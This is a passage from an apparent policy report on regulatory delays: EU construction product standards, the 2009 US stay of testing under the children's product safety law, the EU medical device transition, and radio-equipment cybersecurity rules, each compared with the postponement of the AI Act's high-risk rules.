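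Outdated standards still seem to carry some risk. A member state can set its own product requirements when no harmonised standard exists, but once a standard has been cited, the state generally cannot add requirements for properties the standard omits, even important ones. Germany tried to impose extra requirements on several products that already had harmonised standards, and in 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this broke EU law. An outdated standard can therefore leave a gap that neither the standards bodies nor the national authorities fill. Some countries responded by encouraging optional extra tests and national marks.

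The missing detail left one legal goal with little practical effect. The 2011 Regulation put more emphasis on how construction works affect health and the environment throughout their life, and added a requirement on the sustainable use of natural resources. According to Harlow Consulting, no harmonised standard had fully incorporated the environmental parts of these requirements by July 2024.

Weak enforcement may have mattered at least as much as the standards. In a 2018 survey of 28 countries, 52 percent employed fewer than ten inspectors for construction products, and 38 percent had no dedicated money for laboratory tests. Belgium recorded 17 inspections between 2010 and 2013. Its authorities blamed legal uncertainty while the Regulation was replacing the directive and they were waiting for rules on electronic declarations. This is only one country's explanation, but it shows how unfinished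 rules can also discourage authorities from checking products.

The Building Safety Act 2022 has since given the United Kingdom government the power to ban the sale of unsafe construction products, whether or not a standard covers them. Manufacturers could no longer escape the law because a standard was unfinished, but regulators would still have to decide what "safe" means for each product.

### The Commission's new powers

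In *Regulation (EU) 2024/3110* (2024), the European Parliament and Council kept compulsory standards but let the Commission write the technical rules itself when the standards bodies fail. Parliament's summary of the law, *New Regulation on Construction Products*, cites "persistent delays" in standardisation as a reason for the change.

Under Article 6, the Commission can lay down the properties that manufacturers must declare and the methods for testing them, if both of these conditions are met:

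- CEN or CENELEC has refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that does not comply with the request. The deadline can be no more than three years after they accepted the request.
- The Commission has not made a standard on the same subject compulsory in the past five years, or has done so only with restrictions.

The Commission can use this power more easily than its power to adopt common specifications under the AI Act. It cannot adopt common specifications if it is likely to cite a suitable standard soon, and a standards body can always promise that its text is nearly ready. For construction products, the Commission can act once the deadline has passed, even if it expects the standard a few months later. The rules it sets are also compulsory, unlike common specifications.

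The European Parliament and Council limited the Commission's discretion. A committee of member state representatives must examine its draft, and the Commission must consult the EU-funded interest groups. If a suitable standard arrives later, the Commission must repeal its own rules on the same subject. The Regulation also allows common specifications for a separate set of product requirements, on matters such as safety, under much the same conditions as the AI Act.

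Other provisions deal with the causes of the backlog. The Commission must assess each standard within six months and explain any faults in writing, although Article 5 sets no penalty for a late assessment. If only part of a standard is unsatisfactory, the Commission can make it compulsory with restrictions. The Commission must also tell Parliament and the member states every year how long its assessments took and what share of standards it rejected, which should provide better figures for future disputes over delays.

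Member states can also act on urgent dangers that a standard does not cover. If a government found that a type of cladding gave off toxic smoke that the standard did not test for, it could notify the Commission of a national measure. The Commission would have six months to propose authorising the measure or explain its refusal. It could not authorise the measure if it expected a harmonised standard to cover the problem within a year of the notification. A government with an urgent safety problem could therefore have to wait for a standard, and standards in this sector have often arrived later than planned.

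The new powers will take years to have much effect. The old standards remain in use until the Commission replaces them, one product group at a time, and it then has up to a year to withdraw the old references, as the Croatian Ministry of Physical Planning, Construction and State Assets' *Deadlines, documents and other important information regarding Regulation (EU) 2024/3110* explains. In 2026, the Commission still listed draft requests for standards on products as basic as doors and windows. If CEN accepted such a request at the end of 2026 and had the full three years to carry it out, the Commission could not step in over a missed deadline until the end of 2029.

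## Children's products in the United States after 2008

In 2009, an American product safety law was about to take effect before companies had a settled way to test their products against it. Regulators kept the safety limits in force and suspended only the duty to prove in advance that a product met them. The EU faced a similar problem with its rules for high-risk AI, but in 2026 it postponed the duties themselves.

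### The recalls of 2007

Kids In Danger (2008), a non-profit safety group, counted 231 recalls of children's products in the United States in 2007. The recalls covered more than 46 million items, which had caused at least 657 injuries and 6 deaths. The recalled products included toy trains contaminated with lead, cribs that collapsed and craft kits tainted with a drug, according to Kids In Danger's *2007*. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) attributed 109 of the 2007 recalls to lead.

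Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which became law on 14 August 2008. The Act limited lead, which can damage a child's brain, in every accessible part of products meant mainly for children aged 12 or younger. It also limited certain phthalates, which are used to soften plastic, and made an existing voluntary toy standard compulsory.

| Substance | Limit in parts per million (ppm) | In force from |
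|---|---|---|
| Lead in the product | 600 | 10 February 2009 |
| Lead in the product | 300 | 14 August 2009 |
| Lead in the product | 100 | August 2011 |
| Lead in paint | 90 (previously 600) | 14 August 2009 |
| Certain phthalates in toys and child care articles | 1,000 | 10 February 2009 |

Manufacturers and importers also had to certify that their products complied. For a children's product, they had to base the certificate on tests by an outside laboratory recognised by the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

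Congress had partly allowed for delay. Outside testing for each safety rule would be required only from 90 days after CPSC published its requirements for accrediting the laboratories. But the limits took effect on fixed dates, and the general duty to issue certificates began on 12 November 2008, even if companies did not yet know what the certificates had to include.

### Why testing could not start on time

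At the end of January 2009, CPSC's two commissioners voted to suspend many of the testing and certification duties for a year. The agency explained why in the Federal Register (2009), the US government's official gazette.

CPSC staff were still validating methods for measuring lead in plastics. They had found a method for phthalates, but it was expensive and destroyed the sample, and there was no quick screening test comparable to the x-ray devices that detect lead.

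CPSC had also not yet accredited laboratories for the toy standard, which requires many tests, including for arsenic in surface coatings and for the noise a toy makes. A company that hired a laboratory early might have had to pay for the tests again if the agency later refused to recognise that laboratory.

The agency also had not decided whether companies could test parts instead of finished products. A small clothing company might sew the same button onto 20 different dresses. If it could test parts, it would need only one test of the button, but otherwise it might need to test all 20 dresses.

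The CPSC had received thousands of questions about the Act and could not answer many of them. It had issued 14 proposed and final rules in six months on the previous year's budget. Congress is partly to blame for the delay because it gave the agency much new work and early deadlines but no extra money.

### What the agency suspended

The suspension, called a stay of enforcement, took effect on 10 February 2009, the day the first lead limit began to apply. CPSC still required outside testing for four hazards whose laboratory requirements it had already published.

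| Subject | Safety rule | Outside testing and certification |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in paint | In force | Required for products made after 21 December 2008 |
| Cribs and pacifiers | In force | Required for products made after 20 January 2009 |
| Small parts that can choke a child | In force | Required for products made after 15 February 2009 |
| Lead in metal parts of children's jewellery | In force | Required for products made after 23 March 2009 |
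| Lead in other children's products | In force | Suspended |
| Phthalates | In force | Suspended |
| Toy standard | In force | Suspended |

Older certification rules, such as those for mattresses and cigarette lighters, also stayed in force.

Without the stay, an importer bringing in a shipment of plastic toy trucks in March 2010 would have needed passing results from a recognised laboratory and a certificate before the trucks arrived. Under the stay, it needed neither. But if an inspector had then found 500 ppm of lead in the plastic, the trucks would still have been illegal, because the limit was 300 ppm, and the importer could not have used the stay as a defence.

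The importer therefore still had a reason to test. So did the retailers it supplied, because they also had to comply with the lead limit, as CPSC reminded them in 2011. CPSC acknowledged in *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2009), a notice published that December, that many retailers were demanding outside tests and certificates despite the stay. The stay probably changed little for companies that supplied large retailers, and more for those that sold directly to the public.

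The regulator could suspend the requirement to prove compliance and still enforce the lead limit because Congress had written the limit as a number. An inspector could screen a toy with an x-ray device even if no laboratory had tested it. Without an agreed test, it would have been much harder to enforce a requirement like the one in Article 15 of the AI Act, which calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

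CPSC suspended both the lead limit and the requirement to prove compliance with it for certain parts of children's bicycles, jogging strollers and motor vehicles such as small all-terrain vehicles. Steel parts could contain up to 3,500 ppm of lead, almost 12 times the general limit of 300 ppm. The motor vehicles' battery terminals could be pure lead.

### From one year to almost three

In *Stay of Enforcement of Testing and Certification Requirements*, the voting paper for the commissioners, Martin (2009) described the stay as lasting until the agency had finished its rules and technical work. The published notice set 10 February 2010 as the date when the commissioners would vote to end it. The stay's actual length followed Martin's description more closely than the published date.

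In 2009, CPSC issued more than 20 rules, notices and guidance documents. It determined that certain materials would not exceed the lead limit. In December it adopted an interim policy on components, which let a company certify a product if, for each accessible part and each paint, it had passing test results or a supplier's certificate based on such results.

That month the commission, now with five members, voted unanimously to lift the stay in stages. Testing for bicycle helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks would begin in February 2010. Testing for bicycles would wait until May because there were too few laboratories to do it. The agency extended the stay on lead content testing to February 2011 so that companies could use component tests and its staff could finish defining a "children's product". It left the stay on phthalates and the toy standard in place until further notice.

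In February 2011 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to extend the stay on lead testing again, until 31 December. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011) explains only that the agency had considered several requests for an extension "and other matters", a much less detailed justification than the one it gave in 2009. CPSC had published its laboratory requirements for lead content in October 2009, so it could no longer cite their absence as a reason.

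While the stay was in force, the limit for lead fell from 600 ppm to 300 ppm and then to 100 ppm. Companies had to meet each new limit, but for most products they did not have to show the regulator a test result.

### Small makers and the 2011 amendment

Small firms were central to CPSC's case for the stay. About 81 percent of American manufacturers of toys, dolls and games had fewer than 20 employees, and more than half had fewer than five. Of the craftspeople surveyed in 2000, 64 percent worked alone. Many of these businesses, along with book publishers, had never dealt with the agency before.

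Testing costs small firms more per toy because a laboratory's fee doesn't depend on how many toys the company sells. For illustration, a $500 test would add $10 to the cost of each toy for a craftsman who makes 50, but one cent for a factory that makes 50,000. CPSC called phthalate testing "costly and burdensome" but did not estimate what it would cost small firms.

Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Delays Lead Testing, Certification Requirements* (2009) quoted a description of the stay as "temporary, limited relief" for crafters, clothing manufacturers and toy makers. The relief was limited because they remained liable for the lead in their products. A craftsman who could not afford to test a brass fitting might not know whether it contained too much lead, but selling it was still illegal if it did. The agency's decisions on which materials were safe therefore helped such a business more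 than the stay did, as long as it used those materials.

Congress amended the Act on 12 August 2011. It kept the strict lead limits and independent testing but applied the new 100 ppm limit only to products made from then on, according to CPSC's *2011 Performance and Accountability Report* (2011). It also eased the testing rules for small-batch manufacturers and some printed materials. The smallest firms thus got some lasting relief before the stay on lead testing ended.

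### Recalls during and after the stay

The table's recall counts for all children's products are by calendar year and come from Durrett's *A Decade of Data* (2015), a report for Kids In Danger. The toy figures come from CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe This Holiday* (2013) and cover fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Year | All children's products | Toys | Toys recalled for lead |
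|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 232 | | |
| 2008 | 209 | 172 | 19 |
| 2009 | 143 | 50 | 14 |
| 2010 | 148 | 46 | 3 |
| 2011 | 124 | 34 | 4 |
| 2012 | 97 | 38 | 3 |
| 2013 | 114 | 31 | 0 |

Toy recalls for lead fell from 14 to 3 in fiscal 2010, while the stay on testing for lead content was in force. The suspended testing requirement cannot explain the fall, but other parts of the Act might, because testing for lead in paint had been compulsory since December 2008 and the limits on lead had become stricter. The figures also cannot show whether recalls would have fallen faster without the stay.

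Durrett thought the Act was the most likely reason for the general decline, because recalls had been rising before 2008 and fell afterwards. Durrett also considered the recession but doubted that explanation, because recalls did not rise again when the economy recovered. However, 2007 was an exceptional year. Children's products had only 122 recalls in 2005 and 111 in 2006, about the same as the 124 in 2011, so much of the decline was a return to normal. The evidence on lead is stronger, because recalls for lead across all children's products fell from 109 in 2007 to 3 in 2014.

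Small differences between years mean little. An earlier CPSC release, *New data shows toy recalls declining toy injuries increasing*, gave 9 toy recalls for lead in 2009, not 14.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. In 2012 they fell to 97, but injuries linked to the recalled products rose by 42 percent from the year before, according to Kids In Danger's *KID Releases Report on 2012 Children's Product Recalls* (2013). Toy-related deaths and injuries are a poor measure of the lead rules' effects too, because most of the deaths in 2012 involved tricycles, scooters and other riding toys. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that harm from toxic substances can take years to appear and is hard to trace to a product (*Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026). Nobody seems to have measured how much lead children absorbed because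 of the stay.

### What inspectors found at the ports

CPSC was looking harder for unsafe products in the same years. In early 2008 it set up an import division, which according to CPSC was its first permanent, full-time presence at major ports. By 2011 the agency had 19 people there, who screened more than 9,000 imported products that year.

Recalls fell even though inspections increased, which is impressive because more inspections should uncover more violations. But some of the decline may only mean that the agency was catching unsafe toys earlier, since a toy stopped at the port never needs a recall.

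Port figures are available from before and after the stay on lead testing ended. The first two rows below come from the late 2011 and mid-2012 editions of CPSC's bulletin, *Port Surveillance News*, with the second row calculated by subtraction. The last row comes from a CPSC quarterly report.

| Period | Screenings | Different products stopped | Products stopped per 100 screenings |
|---|---|---|---|
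| October to December 2011 (stay in force) | About 2,900 | About 240 | 8 |
| January to March 2012 | About 3,700 | About 320 | 9 |
| July to September 2012 | 5,907 | 410 | 7 |

The rate hardly changed when testing became compulsory. This is only weak evidence that the requirement made little difference, because inspectors pick out suspicious shipments, and many goods that arrived in early 2012 had probably left the factory before the requirement began.

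In the last quarter, however, inspectors stopped 195 children's products mainly for lead content, for which testing had been compulsory for less than a year, and only 27 for lead in paint, for which it had been compulsory since 2008. Longer experience with testing may have helped, but the difference could also be because more products have plastic or metal parts than painted ones. Inspectors stopped another 37 children's products mainly over certification.

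### Why proof in advance still matters

If companies do not have to test products before selling them, the regulator has to find unsafe ones itself, and it can check very few. In fiscal 2024, about 140 million shipments of children's products entered the United States. CPSC carried out about 66,000 port examinations, including examinations of small parcels. Even if all of them had involved children's products, inspectors would have examined fewer than one shipment in 2,000.

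Once a dangerous product has been sold, it is often too late to fix or remove it. Durrett found that companies had corrected or destroyed about 90 percent of the children's products recalled in 2013 that were still with retailers, but only 4 percent of those that consumers had already bought. A company that sold toys with too much lead in 2010 was fully liable for them, but most of the toys would probably have stayed in children's homes.

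Outside testing can prevent some of those sales if the laboratory is honest and competent. The trade newsletter Product Safety Letter reported that in January 2026 CPSC acted against four Chinese laboratories and warned that products they had tested would need new certificates. GAO found that CPSC had begun to analyse safety violations linked to laboratories owned by manufacturers, but not those linked to independent or government laboratories.

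## Medical devices since 2017

The EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021 with no cited harmonised standards and too few notified bodies to reassess the devices already on sale. The EU applied it to new devices anyway and gave older ones more time, now until the end of 2027 or 2028. Late standards and a lack of assessors were also among the reasons for postponing the high-risk AI rules. Five years of data on medical devices give some idea of which of these two problems causes more delay.

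### Why the EU replaced the older law

Three directives from the 1990s previously governed medical devices, which range from sticking plasters to pacemakers. The directives came under political attack around 2011 because the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for several years used industrial silicone in its breast implants instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* of the device laws (2025). Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe.

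Closer inspection might have stopped the breast implant fraud, but a better standard would not have, because the company was already ignoring what its notified body had approved. The other cases had more to do with manufacturers collecting too little data on the use of some devices in patients.

Legislators adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017 to deal with both weaknesses. A notified body must still assess every medium-risk and high-risk device before sale, but authorities now supervise these bodies more strictly. Manufacturers need stronger clinical evidence and must keep monitoring their devices after sale. Each device gets a unique identifier, and a new European database, EUDAMED, is meant to hold information on devices, certificates and incidents. A parallel regulation covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

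The Regulation also had no lasting exemption for older products. A hip implant on sale since 2005 would eventually have to pass the new assessment, whereas an unchanged AI system can stay exempt from the high-risk rules indefinitely. Reassessing older products protects patients better, but it meant notified bodies had to recheck most of an existing market while also assessing new products.

### How the deadlines moved

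| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| The Regulation applies to new devices | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| Older high-risk devices must comply | May 2024 at the latest | December 2027 |
| Older medium-risk devices must comply | May 2024 at the latest | December 2028 |

Legislators made the first change in April 2020 so that hospitals, authorities and manufacturers could concentrate on the pandemic. Late standards were not the reason, although none would have been ready in May 2020.

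The EU granted the 2023 extension because certification was backlogged. About 17,000 certificates under the old directives were due to expire between January and May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had issued only 1,990 under the Regulation. Without more time, hospitals could have lost many devices they used every day.

To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract with one by that September. It could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device must not pose an unacceptable risk. The application deadline seems to have worked. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded. The Digital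 Omnibus on AI set no comparable condition, so a company can wait until late 2027 to start preparing.

Makers of diagnostic tests have had even longer to comply. The law on these tests took effect on schedule in May 2022, but legislators extended the transition for older tests in January 2022 and again in 2024. The deadlines now fall at the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the test's risk.

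### The first request and its refusal

The Commission did not ask for standards until May 2020, three years after the law was adopted and the same month the law was originally due to apply. CEN and CENELEC refused the request on 16 June, as Medtech Insight's *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?* reported.

*Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards*, an article by the British standards body BSI, explains the dispute. The Commission wanted the standards to cover only what the Regulation required and to use the Regulation's definitions. But most European standards for medical devices are copies of international ones, which committees write to suit many countries' laws. CEN and CENELEC feared that the Commission's conditions would force them to write separate European versions, leaving manufacturers with two sets of standards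 to follow.

The Commission issued a second request on 14 April 2021, six weeks before the law began to apply. Mezher reported in *MDR/IVDR* (2021) that it asked for revisions of about 201 standards and for 27 new ones within three years. This time a standard could keep its own definitions if an annex explained how they differed from the law's, according to AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines*. The standards bodies had largely won the dispute over definitions, but it took ten of the last eleven months before the law applied.

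Because of the refusal, manufacturers could lose the presumption of conformity while still following the same good standards. On 25 May 2021, an infusion pump maker that followed EN 60601-1, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, had a presumption of conformity under the old law. The next day, following the same standard gave a new pump no presumption under the Regulation, though the pump was no less safe. The Commission did not cite EN 60601-1 under the Regulation until June 2026.

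### How many standards the Commission has cited

The European Commission cited the first five standards on 19 July 2021, almost two months after the law took effect. Four were about sterilisation and one was about testing for irritation. The Commission cited the standard on quality management in January 2022 and the one on risk management that May (European Commission, 2026). A simple count understates the importance of these two, because manufacturers of all kinds of device use them.

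By October 2024 the Commission had cited 26 (9 percent) of the 277 standards it had requested for medical devices. It told national authorities in *Standardisation state of play* (2024) that the shortage was "one of the most significant problems" in applying the law, especially for manufacturers and notified bodies. The Commission blamed its own slow procedures, difficulties with the outside consultants who assessed drafts, and a lack of experts on CEN and CENELEC committees. It also mentioned the need to align with international standards and the effect of court rulings. JTC 21 later ran into several of the same problems.

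The Commission has since moved faster, citing 39 more standards between October 2024 and June 2026, compared with 26 in the first three years. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) puts the total at 65, just under a quarter of the number requested. The European Commission's July 2026 draft, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… of XXX amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would add seven, including standards for condoms and surgical lasers.

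Hip and breast implants had prompted the reform, but the Commission cited the standards for them late in this sequence, in January and June 2026 respectively, nine years after legislators adopted the law. Earlier editions of both standards existed throughout, so manufacturers had technical guidance, but following it gave them no presumption of conformity.

### Missing standards or missing assessors?

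If missing standards had been the main obstacle, notified bodies should have struggled to issue certificates until the Commission cited more standards. The table shows the Austrian institute's running totals alongside the number of standards cited by the end of the same month.

| Month | Applications | Certificates issued | Standards cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 | 0 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 16 |
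| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 17 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 26 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 36 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 48 |

The number of applications fell slightly at the end because a few notified bodies changed how they counted them. Subtracting the certificates column from the applications column does not give the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and about 9,700 applications were for changes to existing certificates.

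The number of certificates increased almost ninefold between October 2022 and October 2025, while more than 85 percent of the requested standards remained uncited. The lack of standards therefore cannot have blocked certification entirely.

By October 2024 the Commission had cited 31 percent of the standards requested for diagnostics, more than three times the share for other devices. But diagnostics have later deadlines. The most likely reason is a shortage of assessors, since the new law raised the share of tests that need a notified body from about 8 percent to about 80 percent. Only ten notified bodies could assess diagnostics in spring 2023, rising to 19 by February 2026.

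The Commission's evaluation also found that capacity for other medical devices was insufficient at first but had since reached about the same level as under the old directives. By February 2026, 52 notified bodies could assess medical devices. A lack of resources accounted for only 30 of the 524 reasons they gave for refusing applications. This figure probably understates the shortage, because a busy notified body can put applicants off before they formally apply. But 65 percent of applicants had a signed contract within two months of applying, so most did not wait long to be accepted.

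Most of the waiting now comes after the contract:

| Usual time from contract to certificate | Quality management system only | Quality management system and product |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of notified bodies | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

On average, the file was with the manufacturer rather than the notified body for 58 percent of this time, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of results published in August 2025. Incomplete files cause much of the delay. In February 2026, 38 of the 52 notified bodies said that at most half of the submissions they received were complete.

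Missing standards may be partly to blame for those incomplete files, because a manufacturer without a standard has to guess what its notified body will want. The surveys did not offer missing standards as a reason for refusal, so they cannot test this. But the hardest new requirement was for clinical evidence, and few of the cited standards cover it. Even the one on clinical investigations mainly covers how to run a study properly, but a manufacturer also needs to know how many patients to include and how long to follow them.

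A shortage of notified bodies therefore seems to explain most of the delay up to about 2023, and the effort of producing complete files explains more of it since then. The lack of standards probably made each assessment slower and less predictable but did not determine how long the whole transition took. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because notified bodies for medical devices had decades of experience and older standards, which those that assess biometric systems will lack.

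### Guidance and the "state of the art"

Much of the missing detail came from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities chaired by the Commission. The group has published more than 100 non-binding guidance documents since 2017. The EU had replaced the old directives partly because it found voluntary guidance unsuitable for enforcing a high level of patient safety, but it then relied on more voluntary guidance than before.

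Users have mixed views of the guidance. In the Commission's public consultation, about 41 percent agreed that it made the Regulation clearer. Of 324 responses to an earlier call for evidence, 112 asked for clearer, binding guidance and more agreement between countries. People with complaints are more likely to answer such consultations, so satisfaction among all users may be higher.

National authorities also have a joint procedure for deciding how to classify doubtful products, or whether they are medical devices at all. It takes 347 days on average, and the outcome is not binding.

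Manufacturers kept using older harmonised standards and international ones. The Regulation requires devices to reflect the "state of the art", and the Commission indicated that the latest edition of a standard normally does, even if the Official Journal still lists an earlier one. BSI's article warned that not all notified bodies agreed. If a manufacturer tested a ventilator against the 2018 edition of a standard and a new edition came out in 2021, one notified body might accept the old tests with an explanation, while another might require new ones. The manufacturer would not know which until it had chosen a notified body, and changing to another would take months.

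In practice, notified bodies often decided what counted as compliance. Their decisions were not always consistent, although inconsistent assessment was one of the faults the Regulation was supposed to correct. BioMed (2025), an alliance of European medical societies, warned that two notified bodies could reach different results on devices of the same type. The Commission's evaluation also found that notified bodies and national authorities interpreted the requirements differently.

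Formal disputes between manufacturers and notified bodies over classification became rarer. Nine countries reported 23 decisions on such disputes under the Regulation, while eleven countries had reported 167 under the old directives between 2014 and 2021. Clearer rules may explain the drop, but manufacturers waiting in a long queue also have a strong reason not to argue with their assessors.

In May 2026 the Commission adopted binding rules to make notified bodies' practices more uniform, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. The rules should make the timing of assessments easier to predict, but they do not settle how much clinical evidence a particular implant needs.

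### Common specifications in use

The Commission has used common specifications for medical devices, which makes them a useful precedent for the AI Act. The conditions for adopting them are also looser than the AI Act's. The Commission can adopt them when there is no harmonised standard, when existing standards are insufficient, or when it needs to address a public health concern, and it does not have to show that CEN or CENELEC has failed.

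In July 2022, two months after the diagnostics law took effect, the Commission adopted common specifications for some of the highest-risk tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. A missed infection in donated blood can infect the patient who receives it, so the Commission set the required performance itself. The specifications set out which samples a manufacturer must use to evaluate its test and what results the test must achieve. Since July 2024, manufacturers have had to follow them unless they can justify a solution that is at least as good.

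The Commission had an advantage here because the old law already contained similar specifications for many of these tests. Accuracy is also fairly easy to define for an HIV test, since a laboratory can establish whether a sample is infected. There is no equally simple way to establish whether a hiring tool is fair.

The second example concerns products with no medical purpose, such as dermal fillers, coloured contact lenses and liposuction equipment. Legislators wanted the Regulation to cover them, but only once the Commission had adopted common specifications. It did so in December 2022, and the rules began to apply on 22 June 2023, two years after the rest of the Regulation. Until then, a filler sold only for cosmetic use did not have to meet the Regulation's requirements, although a medical filler made of the same material did.

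The Commission proposed a similar conditional start for the high-risk AI rules, but with a latest possible date. The device rules had no such date, so the Commission's own delay kept them from applying. They have also been slow to produce results. By February 2026, only 13 of the 52 notified bodies reported having issued a certificate for these products or for devices with both a medical and a cosmetic purpose.

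BioMed wants the Commission to go further, and argues there is an "urgent need" for common specifications on medical devices. It considers harmonised standards an inadequate substitute from a clinical perspective. The argument is strong in the case of high-risk implants, where doctors care most about long-term results in patients. But specifications for hundreds of types of device would require many of the same scarce experts, so the Commission would have to choose a few types.

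### The risks of waiting and of not waiting

The extensions allow manufacturers to sell older implants until the end of 2027 on evidence that the EU considered too weak in 2017. By February 2026, notified bodies had issued about 9,700 first-time certificates under the Regulation, compared with about 22,800 in force under the old directives when the EU was preparing the 2023 extension. The comparison is rough because some of the new certificates cover new products and manufacturers have withdrawn some old products, but it suggests that much of the older market had not yet passed the stricter assessment.

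Manufacturers of these devices must already follow the Regulation's rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting serious incidents, so a dangerous implant should come to light sooner than it would have under the old law. Exempt AI systems lack this safeguard. For both devices and AI systems, the limit on significant changes can discourage a company from improving an older product.

The Commission's evaluation found no major safety crisis since the Regulation was introduced. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since the breast implant fraud also went undetected for years. The Commission cannot yet compare incidents involving older and newer devices across the EU, because the EUDAMED database is also late. It scheduled four parts of the database to become compulsory in May 2026, but the part for incident reports was to follow later. Doctors also have little information. Less than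 half of the reports and summaries of clinical investigations from companies surveyed for the evaluation had been published.

Applying the rules on time could also have hurt patients. More than half of medical device companies in the EU have reduced their product ranges because of the new laws' complexity, according to a study by the consultancy EY, summarised in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. That figure does not measure shortages. Dropping one of twelve similar scalpels does little harm, but if a manufacturer drops the only catheter small enough for a newborn's heart, surgeons may have no good alternative.

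Devices for small groups of patients are the most at risk of being discontinued, because the manufacturer must recover the cost of certification from few sales. The EU now requires manufacturers to give warning, normally six months ahead, if they expect an interruption in supply to cause serious harm. These warnings should eventually show how often patients are at risk, which the figures on product ranges cannot show.

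The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) concluded that the new laws had strengthened safety requirements but also reduced the availability of devices and imposed disproportionate costs. It could not fully quantify the costs or the benefits. The 2023 extension was probably justified, because the EU risked losing thousands of devices within five months and nobody could have trained enough assessors in time. The case is weaker for high-risk implants whose manufacturers had known about the requirements since 2017, and the EU sensibly gave these the shorter extension.

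### The 2025 reform and medical AI

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after it proposed delaying the high-risk AI rules, the Commission proposed simplifying both device laws. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the reform would relax the classification of some devices, end the fixed five-year renewal of certificates and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable.

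Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, with some changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Parliament planned to vote on it in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The member states are further behind. Their working party began examining the articles in March, and the Council of the European Union (2026) expected to need more work before agreeing on a position. Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a common text.

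The proposal would also move both medical device laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, as legislators have already done for machinery. Most of the Act would then no longer apply directly to high-risk software for reading X-rays, and the Commission would have to add AI requirements to the device rules.

The change would spare manufacturers some duplication, and a notified body would still check most diagnostic software under the device law. But that check might not cover everything in the AI Act, such as whether the training data represented the patients the software is used on. As with machinery, any gap would last until the Commission wrote the new requirements. The reform also gives device manufacturers a reason to delay preparing for August 2028, because they do not yet know which AI rules they will have to follow.

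## Cybersecurity rules for connected products

Late standards had led the EU to postpone other digital rules before the high-risk AI rules. In 2023 the Commission gave makers of wireless devices, such as baby monitors and smartwatches, an extra year to meet new cybersecurity requirements. A broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will replace those requirements in December 2027. Legislators chose to start that law with a duty that needs no technical standard. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are already using.

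### An extra year for wireless devices

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 covers products that communicate by radio, including anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Three of its requirements concern cybersecurity: a device must not harm networks, must protect users' personal data and privacy, and must help prevent fraud. These requirements apply only to products the Commission selects. It made its selection in October 2021, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30.

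| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission selects the products | 29 October 2021 |
| Commission requests standards | 5 August 2022 |
| Standards due | 30 September 2023 |
| Original date of application | 1 August 2024 |
| Commission cites the standards | January 2025 |
| New date of application | 1 August 2025 |

The Commission took nine months to request the standards and then allowed just under 14 months for writing them. CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine more months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) moved the date, explaining in its recitals that the subject was very complex and that nobody had written harmonised standards on it before, much the same explanation the Commission later gave for AI. The Commission acknowledged that using standards was voluntary, but considered compliance without them "very cumbersome".

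The Commission had a better case for delay here than it later had for hiring tools. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a manufacturer that has no cited standard for these requirements must go to a notified body. If the rules had applied in August 2024, every new model of baby monitor, fitness tracker and connected toy would have needed an outside assessment. Under the AI Act, the lack of a cited standard leads to outside assessment only for biometric systems and some Annex I products.

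The European Commission received 45 responses to its public consultation, 36 of them from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents thought wireless devices were so insecure that manufacturers should have to act urgently, while others wanted a longer delay. Some laboratories said they were ready to start testing. The Commission replied in the memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023* (2023), the version it sent to the Council, that manufacturers could still comply early. They could, but the companies most likely to do so were probably those whose devices were already fairly secure.

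The Commission could postpone the rules quickly, without a new law, because it had set the original date itself in a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to negotiate. Experts from the member states endorsed the postponement unanimously, and the Commission adopted it more than a year before the original date. Companies therefore had plenty of notice, whereas the postponement of the AI rules entered into force six days before their original deadline.

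The one-year delay also turned out to be about the right length. The standards gained legal effect six months after the original date and six months before the new one. A delay of only six months would have given manufacturers almost no time to use them.

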